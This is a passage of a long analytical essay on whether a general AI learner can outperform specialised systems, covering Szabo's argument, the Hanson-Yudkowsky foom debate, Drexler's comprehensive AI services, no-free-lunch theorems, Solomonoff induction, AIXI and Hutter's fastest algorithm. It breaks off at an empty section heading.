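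His lesson also depends on a growing supply of computation. Szabo expected computers to be improving only slowly by the time AGI became possible, and noted in 2011 that growth in processor speeds had already slowed. AI developers have kept using more computation partly by spending much more on it, which they cannot do indefinitely.

Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn to imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of researchers relying too heavily on human knowledge. Developers now also train language models by trial and error on problems where a program can check the answer. That partly meets his objection, but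 he wants systems that keep learning while people use them.

His doubt matters most for discovery, because imitation alone may not take a model past the specialists who wrote its training data.

### Why hard problems need not stop a general system

Szabo supported his argument with computational complexity theory, which describes how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* discusses other writers who use the theory to argue that AI will have little effect. They reason that many important problems get so much harder as they grow that even a far better mind could solve only slightly bigger ones.

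The technologist Ramez Naam, for example, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI, so progress would stop. Gwern objects that the AI could match itself by making a copy, and could do better by using more computers. Naam's calculation shows that each improvement takes more resources than the last, but it doesn't rule out having enough for the next one.

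Gwern objects more broadly that proofs of difficulty usually apply to methods that must find the exact best answer for any input, including the worst one. Relaxing any of these requirements may make the problem much easier. A famous example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. In the worst case, this quickly becomes impractical as the list grows, yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities and, for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

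Another way to make a problem easier is to give up generality. Sorting a million items of any kind by comparing them in pairs takes about 20 million comparisons. But if the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can count how many times each mark occurs and write the marks out in order in about two million simple steps. A general system that detects that it has exam marks can switch to the faster method. Gwern thus supports Wei Dai's reply while accepting that general methods are often slow. The system can easily identify the kind of data in this example, but in other cases that may take most of the effort.

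Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects. Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at about 2882, while the engine Komodo was rated about 3358 in 2016. By the standard rating formula, Komodo should score about 94% against him. If that means winning 94% of games, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a shipping company that removed the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes could gain a major advantage, because its profit margin may be only a few per cent.

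However, Komodo is a specialist. If specialised programs are slightly better than a general learner at each job, they win nearly every contest by the same arithmetic. The general learner benefits only if it has an advantage of its own, such as choosing tools well, or if it can use Komodo too.

### From tools to agents

Some people hope to keep AI as a tool that gives advice and leaves people to act on it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argued that such tools will lose to agents, systems that act on their own. One reason is that a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its software act alone can undercut one that doesn't.

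Gwern's other reason is that agents can learn better, because they can choose what to compute, which examples to study, what experiment to run and which other programs to call. Suppose an agent tries three scheduling programs on an airline's timetable and checks each result for clashes. It can remember which program worked and start with that one next time. The agent can then learn to choose specialists through practice, much as Gwern had said in 2011 that people learn to use tools by trying them.

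This makes Szabo's claim about choosing less convincing where results are quick to check. Counting clashes in a timetable takes a moment, but finding out whether a drug-design program chose a good drug can take years, so an agent gets little practice from it. An agent also doesn't have to be general. A share-trading program may buy and sell all day without anyone's approval and be unable to do anything else. Gwern gives good reasons to expect more autonomous software, but that software could still be highly specialised.

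### Which of Szabo's premises the replies deny

Apart from Sutton, these critics mostly don't dispute the premise that Szabo's argument most depends on, that general learning is far slower than specialised learning. They argue that a general system can do well despite this.

| Reply | What it denies | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern, in the blog comments | A general learner must beat the specialists to earn its keep, and needs expert knowledge to use their tools | General learning is slow |
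| Wei Dai | Specialists already exist wherever they would be useful, and only specialists can choose among them well | Specialised algorithms are more efficient where they exist |
| The commenter on the human economy | Specialised processes always beat general ones | People may be unable to build a general process that good |
| Nesov and Wei Dai, on timing | Specialised software will do nearly all intellectual work before AGI arrives | All Szabo's other premises |
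| Sutton | Methods with a lot of built-in human knowledge stay ahead | A learner with no assumptions is hopelessly slow, and the best finished system may be specialised |
| Gwern, on complexity | The slowness of general methods limits what a general system can do | Exact, fully general methods are slow |
| Gwern, on agents | Choosing tools needs a different specialist in each field | Choosing is hard where results take years to check |

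## The case for many specialised systems and no single winner

Wei Dai and Gwern imagined a general learner that directs the world's specialists. Other writers expect AI as a whole to become able to do almost anything, perhaps quickly, but doubt that any one system will have most of that ability. The economist Robin Hanson, the engineer Eric Drexler and a group that includes Yann LeCun have each defended a version of this view, for different reasons.

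### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

In 2008 Hanson began debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to eventually "go FOOM", becoming far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours. Hanson agreed that AI could make the whole economy grow faster, but he didn't think one small system could outgrow everyone else.

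They disagreed about whether ability comes mainly from a mind's architecture or its content. Architecture is the general design a mind uses for every subject, such as how it learns and stores memories, and content is what it knows about particular subjects. Hanson thinks content matters much more, and that it builds up slowly in many places at once.

Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools, use those to build better tools, and so on. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson argues that if a small group could outpace the rest of the world by improving its own tools, this one should have done so. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Besides a few key insights, a tool needs thousands of small insights "that usually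 accumulate from a large community of tool builders ...".

Hanson compares minds to cities. In 2002 the land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion, mainly because of how people there organise themselves, yet nobody has a theory of cities good enough to design a better one from scratch. People improve cities one detail at a time. Hanson expects the same of minds, whose parts also depend on each other in complicated ways.

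In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after a live debate in 2011, Hanson says the key issue is how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If a few huge ones remain, the first team to find one might build an AI that finds the next before all its rivals combined. That AI might eventually learn specific subjects faster than the rest of the world. If most insights are small, rivals can keep up. Hanson points out that in most industries the value of innovation comes mainly from many small improvements, and that experienced AI researchers usually recognise a "new" architecture as a rearrangement of old ones.

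Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the human brain. It is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and it doesn't seem to take a thousand times as many genes to build as a chimpanzee's. Yet of the two, only humans do science. He infers that a modest change in architecture can greatly increase ability in every subject. Hanson replies that the decisive change was culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, and culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it to accumulate.

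Content and architecture each explain part of the evidence. Human brains have changed little since people lived by hunting and gathering, so content must account for most of the progress since then. But chimpanzees that live among people don't learn human science, so a mind also needs an architecture that can absorb the content.

Yudkowsky also expects a feedback loop, in which an AI rewrites its own learning algorithm and uses the better algorithm to make further improvements, much as an investor reinvests interest. If a $100 bond pays $10 a year, an owner who spends the interest receives $300 over thirty years, while one who reinvests it at the same rate gains about $1,645. Reinvesting changes growth from linear (y = mt) to exponential (dy/dt = my). People have added to their knowledge for thousands of years, but always with the same kind of brain.

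Yudkowsky doesn't think such equations can describe a real AI, and he knows that self-improvement can stall. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs faster, can speed itself up once and then has nothing left to improve. The bond example also doesn't show that one system would get ahead, because the rest of the economy reinvests its gains too and starts with far more to reinvest.

### What AlphaGo Zero showed

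In 2017 Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned Go only by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the debate. The program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better. It was also simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two, and DeepMind had not needed a market of other companies to supply specialised parts. Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But he noted that people had the same rules to practise with and still took centuries to learn to play well.

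Hanson replied that DeepMind had found one more simple, general tool. Programmers already had several, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and these beat people at many narrow tasks without producing human-level AI. Most real problems need such complicated combinations of tools that managing the complexity is the main difficulty. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both capable and broad, and that one program with a simple design was weak evidence about them.

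AlphaGo Zero does show that accumulated human content can be unnecessary, at least where a program can generate its own. The rules of Go are a perfect simulation of Go, so the program could play any number of games and always determine the winner. Szabo's complaint about poor simulations applies to running a hospital but not to Go.

Language models are better evidence, because they are broad. They support Hanson's view that content is important, since they learn from an enormous body of human writing. But Hanson had admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and he conceded in 2011 that it still didn't learn fast. Yudkowsky thought such knowledge was useless without the right algorithms, like "a tape recorder playing back human words". He was largely right about that, since a fairly simple training method got far more out of ordinary text than Cyc's staff got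 out of decades of careful work.

Hanson's conclusion also requires content to stay spread out, which now looks doubtful for anything people have written down, because one company can train one model on much of it. The content that remains scattered is mostly private records and skills that nobody has put into words. But several rival companies sell models of similar ability, which is closer to what Hanson expected. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's forecast, which was about an AI that can redesign itself.

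### Drexler's growing set of services

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson explains that he expects many systems because most innovations are small, while Drexler expects them because most tasks are small. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of services that each do a limited job with limited resources.

A limited job can still require broad knowledge. A translation service puts a text into another language and then stops. It might need to know a lot about chemistry, history and psychology to do this extremely well, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

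The collection of services becomes general because some of them develop new ones. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of such tasks. Progress could then become extremely fast without any program rewriting itself, because one set of stable programs would design and test another. A translation service, for example, would not need to be able to do AI research.

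Something must match each request to a service. Drexler suggests describing both by lists of numbers, so that similar tasks and services lie close together in an imaginary space. In a toy version with two numbers, a request to translate a photographed road sign might score 0.9 for language and 0.4 for vision. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists. For a pure language service, (1, 0), it is

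0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.91,

and for a pure vision service, (0, 1), it is about 0.41. Real systems use up to thousands of numbers. Drexler cites a method that finds the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million lists in milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the request goes to a slower one that can train a new specialist, and if that fails, to a still slower one that does AI research.

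Drexler writes that such a collection of specialised systems "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". He expects general intelligence but sees no need to put it in a single agent. An agent that did everything would have to divide the work in the same way internally, where people could no longer see it.

Drexler cites a 2017 translation model that contained thousands of small networks as evidence that learning systems divide labour. One component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of these networks, which came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning during training, without being assigned them. The example supports his view that specialisation is valuable, but not his view that separate systems are needed. The small networks learned together inside one model, and none could have been sold for use on its own.

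### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, partly agrees with it. He expects AI services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For example, a program might learn to imitate lawyers well enough from court documents without understanding law as they do. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine "in a way that's competitive with unified agents".

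Ngo gives the essay he was writing as an example of a task that is hard to divide. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations, reading and background knowledge and which kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how to split this between one service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. He accepts that a mind can have parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each part does, because systems that learn their own internal structure already outperform those that people divide up by hand.

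Many jobs also need the same abilities, so combining them may take less training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten services each need 80 units of training to understand language and 20 for their own job. Training them separately takes 1,000 units, while training one system for all ten takes 280. Drexler could save just as much by making language a separate service that the other ten call. But this works only if understanding the language can be separated from doing the job, which Ngo doubts.

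Ngo's other concern is the overseer that would combine services for new and complicated tasks. It would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans, so it looks much like the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too, in which case they disagree only about how well it would compete.

Ngo also expects firms to remove people from the process. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy is an unnecessary expense. Drexler argues that speed matters mostly in tactics, and that leaders have time to consider strategic advice and will want to keep their authority. Leaders may well want to keep it, but shareholders could still decide that they cost too much.

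Ngo thinks unified agents would overtake collections of services in the long run because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves. He doesn't measure that efficiency, nor does Drexler measure what services lose by being separate.

Four years later Drexler acknowledged that he had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models had shown that one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He added that developers still adapt these models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions. His account now describes the services customers buy better than the systems developers build, because a firm that pays for separate translation and programming services can get the same underlying model for both.

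### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Yann LeCun thinks general intelligence is a mistaken goal. On a podcast in December 2025 he called the concept "complete BS", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that people only seem general to themselves, and gave the example of chess, which they play badly because they can't remember enough positions to search through the possible moves.

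Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines that could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all.

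In their February 2026 reply, Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say it would make little difference if they were, because people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed. Walking feels easier than chess, yet engineers found it much easier to build a chess champion than a robot that moves as well as a person, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

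Both arguments apply too widely. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but it isn't a general learner. Every finite system, including any that Goldfeder and colleagues might build, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Most possible problems interest no one. In the medical records example, nearly all of the 2^1,024 possible rules are patternless lists of yes and no. The number of useful problems a system can learn to solve matters more.

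On that measure, Hassabis has the stronger argument about chess. People can't search millions of positions, but they wrote programs that do, and those programs beat Carlsen. A comparison of unaided players leaves out this kind of generality.

### Is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" a general learner?

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for specialised systems instead of AGI. They argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. That rules out universal intelligence, but AGI needs only a large, finite set of tasks. Their main argument for a finite set is negative transfer, where training on one task makes a model worse at another. They accept that tasks with a common structure can help each other, so how much breadth hurts performance depends on the tasks. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no learning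 method is best for every problem.

Their example is AlphaFold, whose designers concentrated on proteins. They doubt that an AI that also folded laundry could predict protein structures as well, unless it contained something like a separate protein specialist. They think this is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson. As computation grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build such a system, but it will still benefit from working only on proteins. This is a useful correction to the view that Sutton's history proves one model should do everything.

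They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as the goal. SAI can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

If SAI is one system, it is a general learner in the sense used here, and its target is in one way higher than AGI, because it has to exceed people, not just match them. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid the word "general" because they reserve it for something that can do literally everything. They argue that the wording matters because calling humans general has led researchers to make imitating humans their goal. That is a reasonable objection to the word, but the system they describe is just as broad without it.

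Part of their disagreement with AGI's supporters remains after the change of words. Suppose a system studies proteins for a week and produces a protein program, then studies laundry and produces a laundry program. Both programs are specialised, but the system that made them is general, which illustrates Chollet's distinction between the process and the artifact. The advice to keep proteins and laundry apart concerns the finished programs, so a believer in general learners could accept it.

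Goldfeder and colleagues might reply that the learner should also consist of many systems. They expect no single system to adapt as people do, and they favour a hierarchy of different models. But something in that hierarchy must decide which model should handle an unfamiliar task, which raises Ngo's question about the overseer again.

Measuring SAI by speed also requires choosing tasks and deciding how much each one counts. Suppose one learner masters proteins in a day and laundry in 100 days, while another takes 30 days for each. With equal weights, the second learner is faster, averaging 30 days to the first's 50.5. If proteins count for 90% of the total, the first is faster, averaging 10.9 days to the second's 30. The definition includes only tasks with "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave for others to define. They criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would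 take an ever-growing set of tasks, but their own measure has much the same problem.

### How far they agree with Szabo

Hanson, Drexler, and Goldfeder et al. agree with Szabo that dividing up knowledge and work is a main source of ability, and they also doubt that one mind could do everything better than a world of specialists. None of them accepts his view that general learning is a late and nearly worthless addition to the economy.

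Hanson's view is closest to Szabo's. He too thinks a newcomer mostly lacks a vast amount of detailed knowledge, but he expects very rapid growth once AI can replace most workers, with the gains spread across many firms. The ability to create new specialists is central to Drexler's model, and the SAI proposed by LeCun's group would consist almost entirely of that ability. Szabo had told Wei Dai that learning and choosing would themselves remain specialties. Drexler and LeCun's group thus concede much of what Dai wanted, but they deny that the ability to create specialists has to belong to one agent or one model.

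How much supporters of specialised systems disagree with supporters of AGI depends on what counts as one system. A company might run a million copies of a single model, each with different instructions and tools. Drexler could call this a collection of services, and Yudkowsky could call it one AI. They would still disagree about what happens when a new subject arises. If teaching it to the existing model costs less than building an equally good specialist, abilities will tend to concentrate in a few models. If it costs more, developers will have a reason to keep separate systems.

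## How much data and computation does generality cost?

Teaching an existing model a new subject takes data (examples or experiments to learn from) and computation (the steps a computer performs on that data). Szabo doesn't distinguish between the two when he says that general learning is exponentially slower than specialised learning. In theory, a general learner can learn with surprisingly little extra data, but the methods that achieve this need impossible amounts of computation.

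### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The best-known results against general learners are the no-free-lunch theorems, which Goldfeder and colleagues cited in their case against AGI. David Wolpert published the first theorem, on learning from labelled examples, in 1996. It shows that all learners have the same average accuracy if every possible problem is given equal weight.

Suppose there are three kinds of mushroom, each either edible (E) or poisonous (P). A learner sees the labels of the first two and has to predict the third. One learner, Copy, expects the third to match the first two if they agree, and otherwise predicts that it is edible. Another, Contrary, always predicts the opposite of Copy. There are eight ways to label three kinds of mushroom:

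| True labels | Copy predicts | Contrary predicts |
|---|---|---|
| E, E, E | E (right) | P (wrong) |
| E, E, P | E (wrong) | P (right) |
| E, P, E | E (right) | P (wrong) |
| E, P, P | E (wrong) | P (right) |
| P, E, E | E (right) | P (wrong) |
| P, E, P | E (wrong) | P (right) |
| P, P, E | P (wrong) | E (right) |
| P, P, P | P (right) | E (wrong) |

Both learners are right four times out of eight. Any other learner would be too, because each pair of labels for the first two mushrooms appears once with the third mushroom edible and once with it poisonous.

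Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give an exact version. Let X be a finite set of things to label and Y the set of possible labels, with |Y| labels in all. If every way of labelling X is equally likely, then for any learner and any training examples, the expected share of errors on the remaining items is

(|Y| − 1) / |Y|.

That is a half for two labels and 25/26 for the letters of the alphabet, the same as random guessing.

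Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. Let f be a problem, m the number of different solutions an algorithm has tried, and Φ any measure of how good those solutions are. Then for any two search algorithms A and B,

Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B),

where E is the expected value and each sum runs over every possible f.

For example, three shops each charge £1 or £2 for the same loaf, and a shopper has time to visit two. There are eight possible sets of prices. The shopper finds a £1 loaf in six of them, whichever two shops they visit, even if they use the first shop's price to choose the second.

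These theorems rule out a learner that is best at everything. But they are no reason to prefer specialists, because specialists and general learners perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Both theorems count examples seen or solutions tried, not running time, so they cannot show that general learners need more computation.

### Why structure changes the answer

The theorems depend on giving all possible problems equal weight. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this is strange. Even if the sky has been blue every day for a thousand years, a learner that gives equal weight to every possible sequence of colours must consider green as likely as blue tomorrow.

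Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that he weights all problems equally as a mathematical tool and never meant to recommend doing so. In his analysis, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. For example, researchers have spent thousands of person-years on finding the shortest route through a list of cities, and have presumably ended up with algorithms that suit the routes they care about.

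However, Wolpert and Macready argue that the structure of real problems justifies choosing an algorithm only if somebody knows what that structure is and chooses accordingly. Suppose a shopper finds a £2 loaf at one end of a street and wants a cheaper one. The shopper should try the far end next if neighbouring shops usually charge the same, but should go next door if they usually charge different prices. Wolpert and Macready prove that the algorithms are again equal when averaged over all the ways problems could be distributed.

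This supports Szabo's view that a learner needs prior knowledge, but it doesn't show that the knowledge must be about a single subject. An assumption that holds in chemistry, law and cooking would help a general learner in all three.

### Betting on simple explanations

The usual candidate for such an assumption is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Mathematicians make it exact using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A short program can print a million ones, but printing the results of a particular series of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list of results.

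Nearly all possible data are as patternless as coin tosses. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of any given length can be compressed by twenty bits or more. The no-free-lunch average is therefore taken almost entirely over problems with no pattern to find, which no specialist could solve either.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that if simple problems are more likely than complicated ones, some learners do better than chance on average. They call this first result "extremely weak", because the advantage may be tiny. They then describe a learner that always chooses the simplest rule that fits its examples. If the true rule takes K bits to describe, and the learner sees a small random sample of a large collection, its share of errors on the rest is at most about

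2K / (number of examples).

With a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 examples, that is about 2%, ignoring some smaller constants. The learner needs no knowledge of the subject, but the examples must be varied. In one of their cases, the items are the sixteen four-bit strings, and the correct label for each is its first bit. A learner trained only on the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably label every string 0 and get the eight beginning with 1 wrong.

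Wolpert replies that such work doesn't refute his theorems, since it assumes that some problems are more likely than others. He is right, and Lattimore and Hutter don't deny making an assumption, but they defend it as favouring no particular kind of structure. Whether it suits the problems people care about is an empirical question.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) turned each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks into a small picture, with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on the pictures. These networks are designed on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, which makes no sense for a table. They still performed well, and Goldblum and colleagues could explain almost all of this performance by the networks' bias towards simple rules.

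The same team tested GPT-3, an early large language model, on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i counts up from 0. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences with longer formulas. A smaller model, GPT-2, favoured simple sequences even before training, when its adjustable numbers were still random. So part of the preference comes from the design of these networks, and training on text strengthens it.

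*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) covers a case small enough to compare directly with the theorem. Seven yes-or-no inputs allow 128 combinations and 2^128 possible rules. Averaged over all those rules, a neural network is wrong half the time on combinations it hasn't seen, as Wolpert proved, but it does better than chance on the simple rules.

These experiments are good evidence that one broad assumption is useful in many unrelated subjects, but they don't show that it is as good as expert knowledge in any of them. Goldblum and colleagues also note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input. A transformer can therefore fail to learn a rule that is simple to state but takes many steps to apply.

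### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff took the preference for simplicity to its limit with a method that considers every possible program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight.

Solomonoff's method gives each program of l bits a weight of 2^−l, the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit program about 1 in a million. To predict what comes next, the method discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

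Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs still fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 010101 and then only ones. (The lengths are invented.) The shorter program has 2^5 = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, that the next bit is 0. A 0 would rule out the longer program.

Predicting by a weighted majority of programs needs little data because wrong programs lose their votes quickly. Suppose the shortest correct program has 1,000 bits, so its weight is 2^−1,000. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. The correct program always keeps its weight, so the majority can be wrong at most 1,000 times, however long the data continue.

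The result also covers environments that involve chance. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives it in this form. Let p_t be the true probability that bit number t is a 0, q_t the probability that Solomonoff's method gives, and K the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment. Then

Σ E[(q_t − p_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K,

apart from a constant that is the same for every environment. The sum runs over all future predictions. For K = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 347. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the method could make about 34,700 errors of that size, but no more, in an endless series of predictions.

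A specialist that already knows 800 of the 1,000 bits has only 200 left to learn. Hutter notes that such knowledge lowers the limit on total error roughly in proportion, here to about 69. Being general therefore raises that limit about fivefold, which is far less than an exponential increase.

The learner in the medical records example made no assumptions and gave every rule the same weight, so it had to see about a billion kinds of patient once each record listed thirty facts. If one fact decides the outcome, a learner that prefers short programs needs a few bits to specify which fact, plus a fixed number for the rest of the program. Going from ten facts to thirty adds fewer than two bits.

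K can also be very large. If the treatment worked for a patternless selection of the billion kinds of patient, the shortest description would be about a billion bits long, and nobody could learn the rule without seeing nearly every kind. Szabo and Hanson think the economy is more like this, with a vast number of local details that no short rule would produce. Solomonoff's method gives a newcomer no shortcut to those details.

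### From prediction to action

Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. At each step the agent performs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI considers every possible environment program that is consistent with its history so far, again giving a program of l bits the weight 2^−l. For each possible action, it calculates the expected total reward across these environments, assuming it acts as well as possible afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest total.

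Hutter admits that no acting agent can have a guarantee like the one for prediction, because an agent may not get a second chance after a mistake, whereas a predictor can carry on with the next bit. He gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out, then stops for good before it could learn to recharge itself. He concludes that such a robot must start with some abilities built in, as animals have reflexes and children have parents. This conclusion is close to Szabo's view of how people learn.

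AIXI is uncomputable because running it would require determining whether each program that fits the data will eventually produce another output or run forever without producing one, and no procedure can do this for every program.

Hutter therefore designed a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXItl. It considers only programs for controlling the agent that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program must also estimate its future reward, and AIXItl accepts only programs that it can prove never overestimate. At every step it runs all the accepted programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. This takes on the order of

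t × 2^l

computing steps for each action. Before it starts, AIXItl also has to check every possible proof up to a chosen length, which Hutter expects to take much longer still.

### How fast the search grows

Szabo's argument is strongest here. A 100-bit program is about as long as twelve letters of ordinary text, yet there are 2^100, or about 10^30, such programs. A computer testing a million a second would need about 4 × 10^16 years to try them all, roughly three million times the age of the universe.

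Suppose a specialist already knows 80 of the 100 bits. That leaves 2^20 programs, about a million, which the same computer can test in a second. For prediction, this knowledge lowers Solomonoff's limit from about 35 to about 7. It therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of about five and the computation by a factor of about 10^24.

Hutter illustrates the difference with encryption. In RSA, a widely used system, anyone can encrypt a message with a public number, but decrypting it requires the two prime numbers that multiply to give the public one. The instruction "find the two primes, then decrypt" is very short, so AIXI could learn it from very little data. But nobody knows a fast way to find the primes when the public number is large. AIXI avoids this difficulty only because it is defined without any limit on computing time.

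AIXItl needs time exponential in l, the length of the programs that control the agent. Szabo's claim that the time is exponential in the size of the environment isn't quite right, because a huge environment may allow a short program that does well, as when a simple thermostat controls the temperature of a large building. But this makes little practical difference, because useful programs are usually far longer than 100 bits.

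### Szabo and Gwern on AIXI

AIXI specialises as it learns, and Gwern compared this to partial evaluation, in which a programmer fixes some of a program's inputs in advance to get a faster program for the remaining cases. He also argued that the exponent depends on the complexity of the whole environment, which may be very small and doesn't grow.

He is right about data. After enough observations, Solomonoff's method predicts almost as well as a specialist that knew the environment from the start. But this doesn't make the learner computationally efficient. It has to run a program to see what it predicts, so it must run all 10^30 candidates before it can discard any of them. AIXItl doesn't get faster with experience either, because it runs every accepted program at every step. An engineer could add something like partial evaluation, but that would be a different design from the one the two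 men were discussing.

Gwern's point about complexity has a similar difficulty. The laws of physics may have a short description, and perhaps everything in the economy follows from them and from how the universe began. But no computer could work out next month's steel price that way. A practical learner has to describe the economy in terms of firms, contracts and machines, and that description is very long.

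Another commenter on Szabo's blog objected that nobody can write AIXI, because it needs infinite computing power. Any version that runs must include shortcuts, and the more its designers specialise the shortcuts, the better it usually performs. Gwern answered that he understood this and that it didn't refute him. The objection rules out AIXI as a competitor in any real market. It also weakens Szabo's case, because he used AIXI as his model of a general learner, and the slowness of an algorithm nobody can build is poor evidence about general learners that people can build.

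Hutter himself agrees with much of what Szabo says about practice, and writes that designers should provide special-purpose methods from the start to reduce computation. Goertzel (2010), in *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?*, also thinks that minds with scarce resources must rely on specialised techniques, but suggests that they can rely more on searching all the possibilities as resources grow. Blind search would require extraordinary growth, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs.

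### Hutter's "fastest and shortest" algorithm

Another of Hutter's results seems to show that generality requires almost no extra computation either. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a single method that solves any precisely stated problem almost as quickly as the best specialised program for it, even if nobody has discovered that program yet.

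The method starts from any correct program for the problem, however slow, and divides the computer's time between three jobs:

- It spends 10% of the time going through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time limit.
- It spends 10% working out those time limits for the problem at hand.
- It spends 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for one step, then from the beginning for two, then four, and so on, so that it can switch if a faster program turns up.

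The repeated restarts multiply the running time by at most four. Since this job gets only 80% of the computer, the total factor is 4 / 0.8 = 5. If p is any program that provably solves the problem within time t_p, the general method takes at most

5 × t_p + d × (time needed to calculate t_p) + c

steps. The constants d and c depend on p but not on the size of the particular case.

Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about 2n³ steps, and other known methods need only about n^2.81 for large n. Suppose an undiscovered method takes about n² log n steps, and a proof of this exists. Hutter's algorithm would find that method and, for large enough tables, would be at most about five times slower. A general procedure can therefore come within a small factor of any specialised algorithm that has such a proof, once the problems are large enough.

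The constant c covers the time needed to find the proof, and it grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, c is more than 10^300 steps. No computer could finish that many, so "large enough" means tables far bigger than any that could exist. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and accepts that they spoil the method's practical use.

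The method also requires a precisely stated problem, so it can't be used for tasks such as recognising cats in photographs. Still, the result rules out one version of Szabo's claim, that a general method must be exponentially slower than a specialised one on every problem. Hutter's method is slower because it searches blindly for the specialised algorithm, and he suggests that better ways of finding proofs could reduce the constants.

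### Trained models do not start blind

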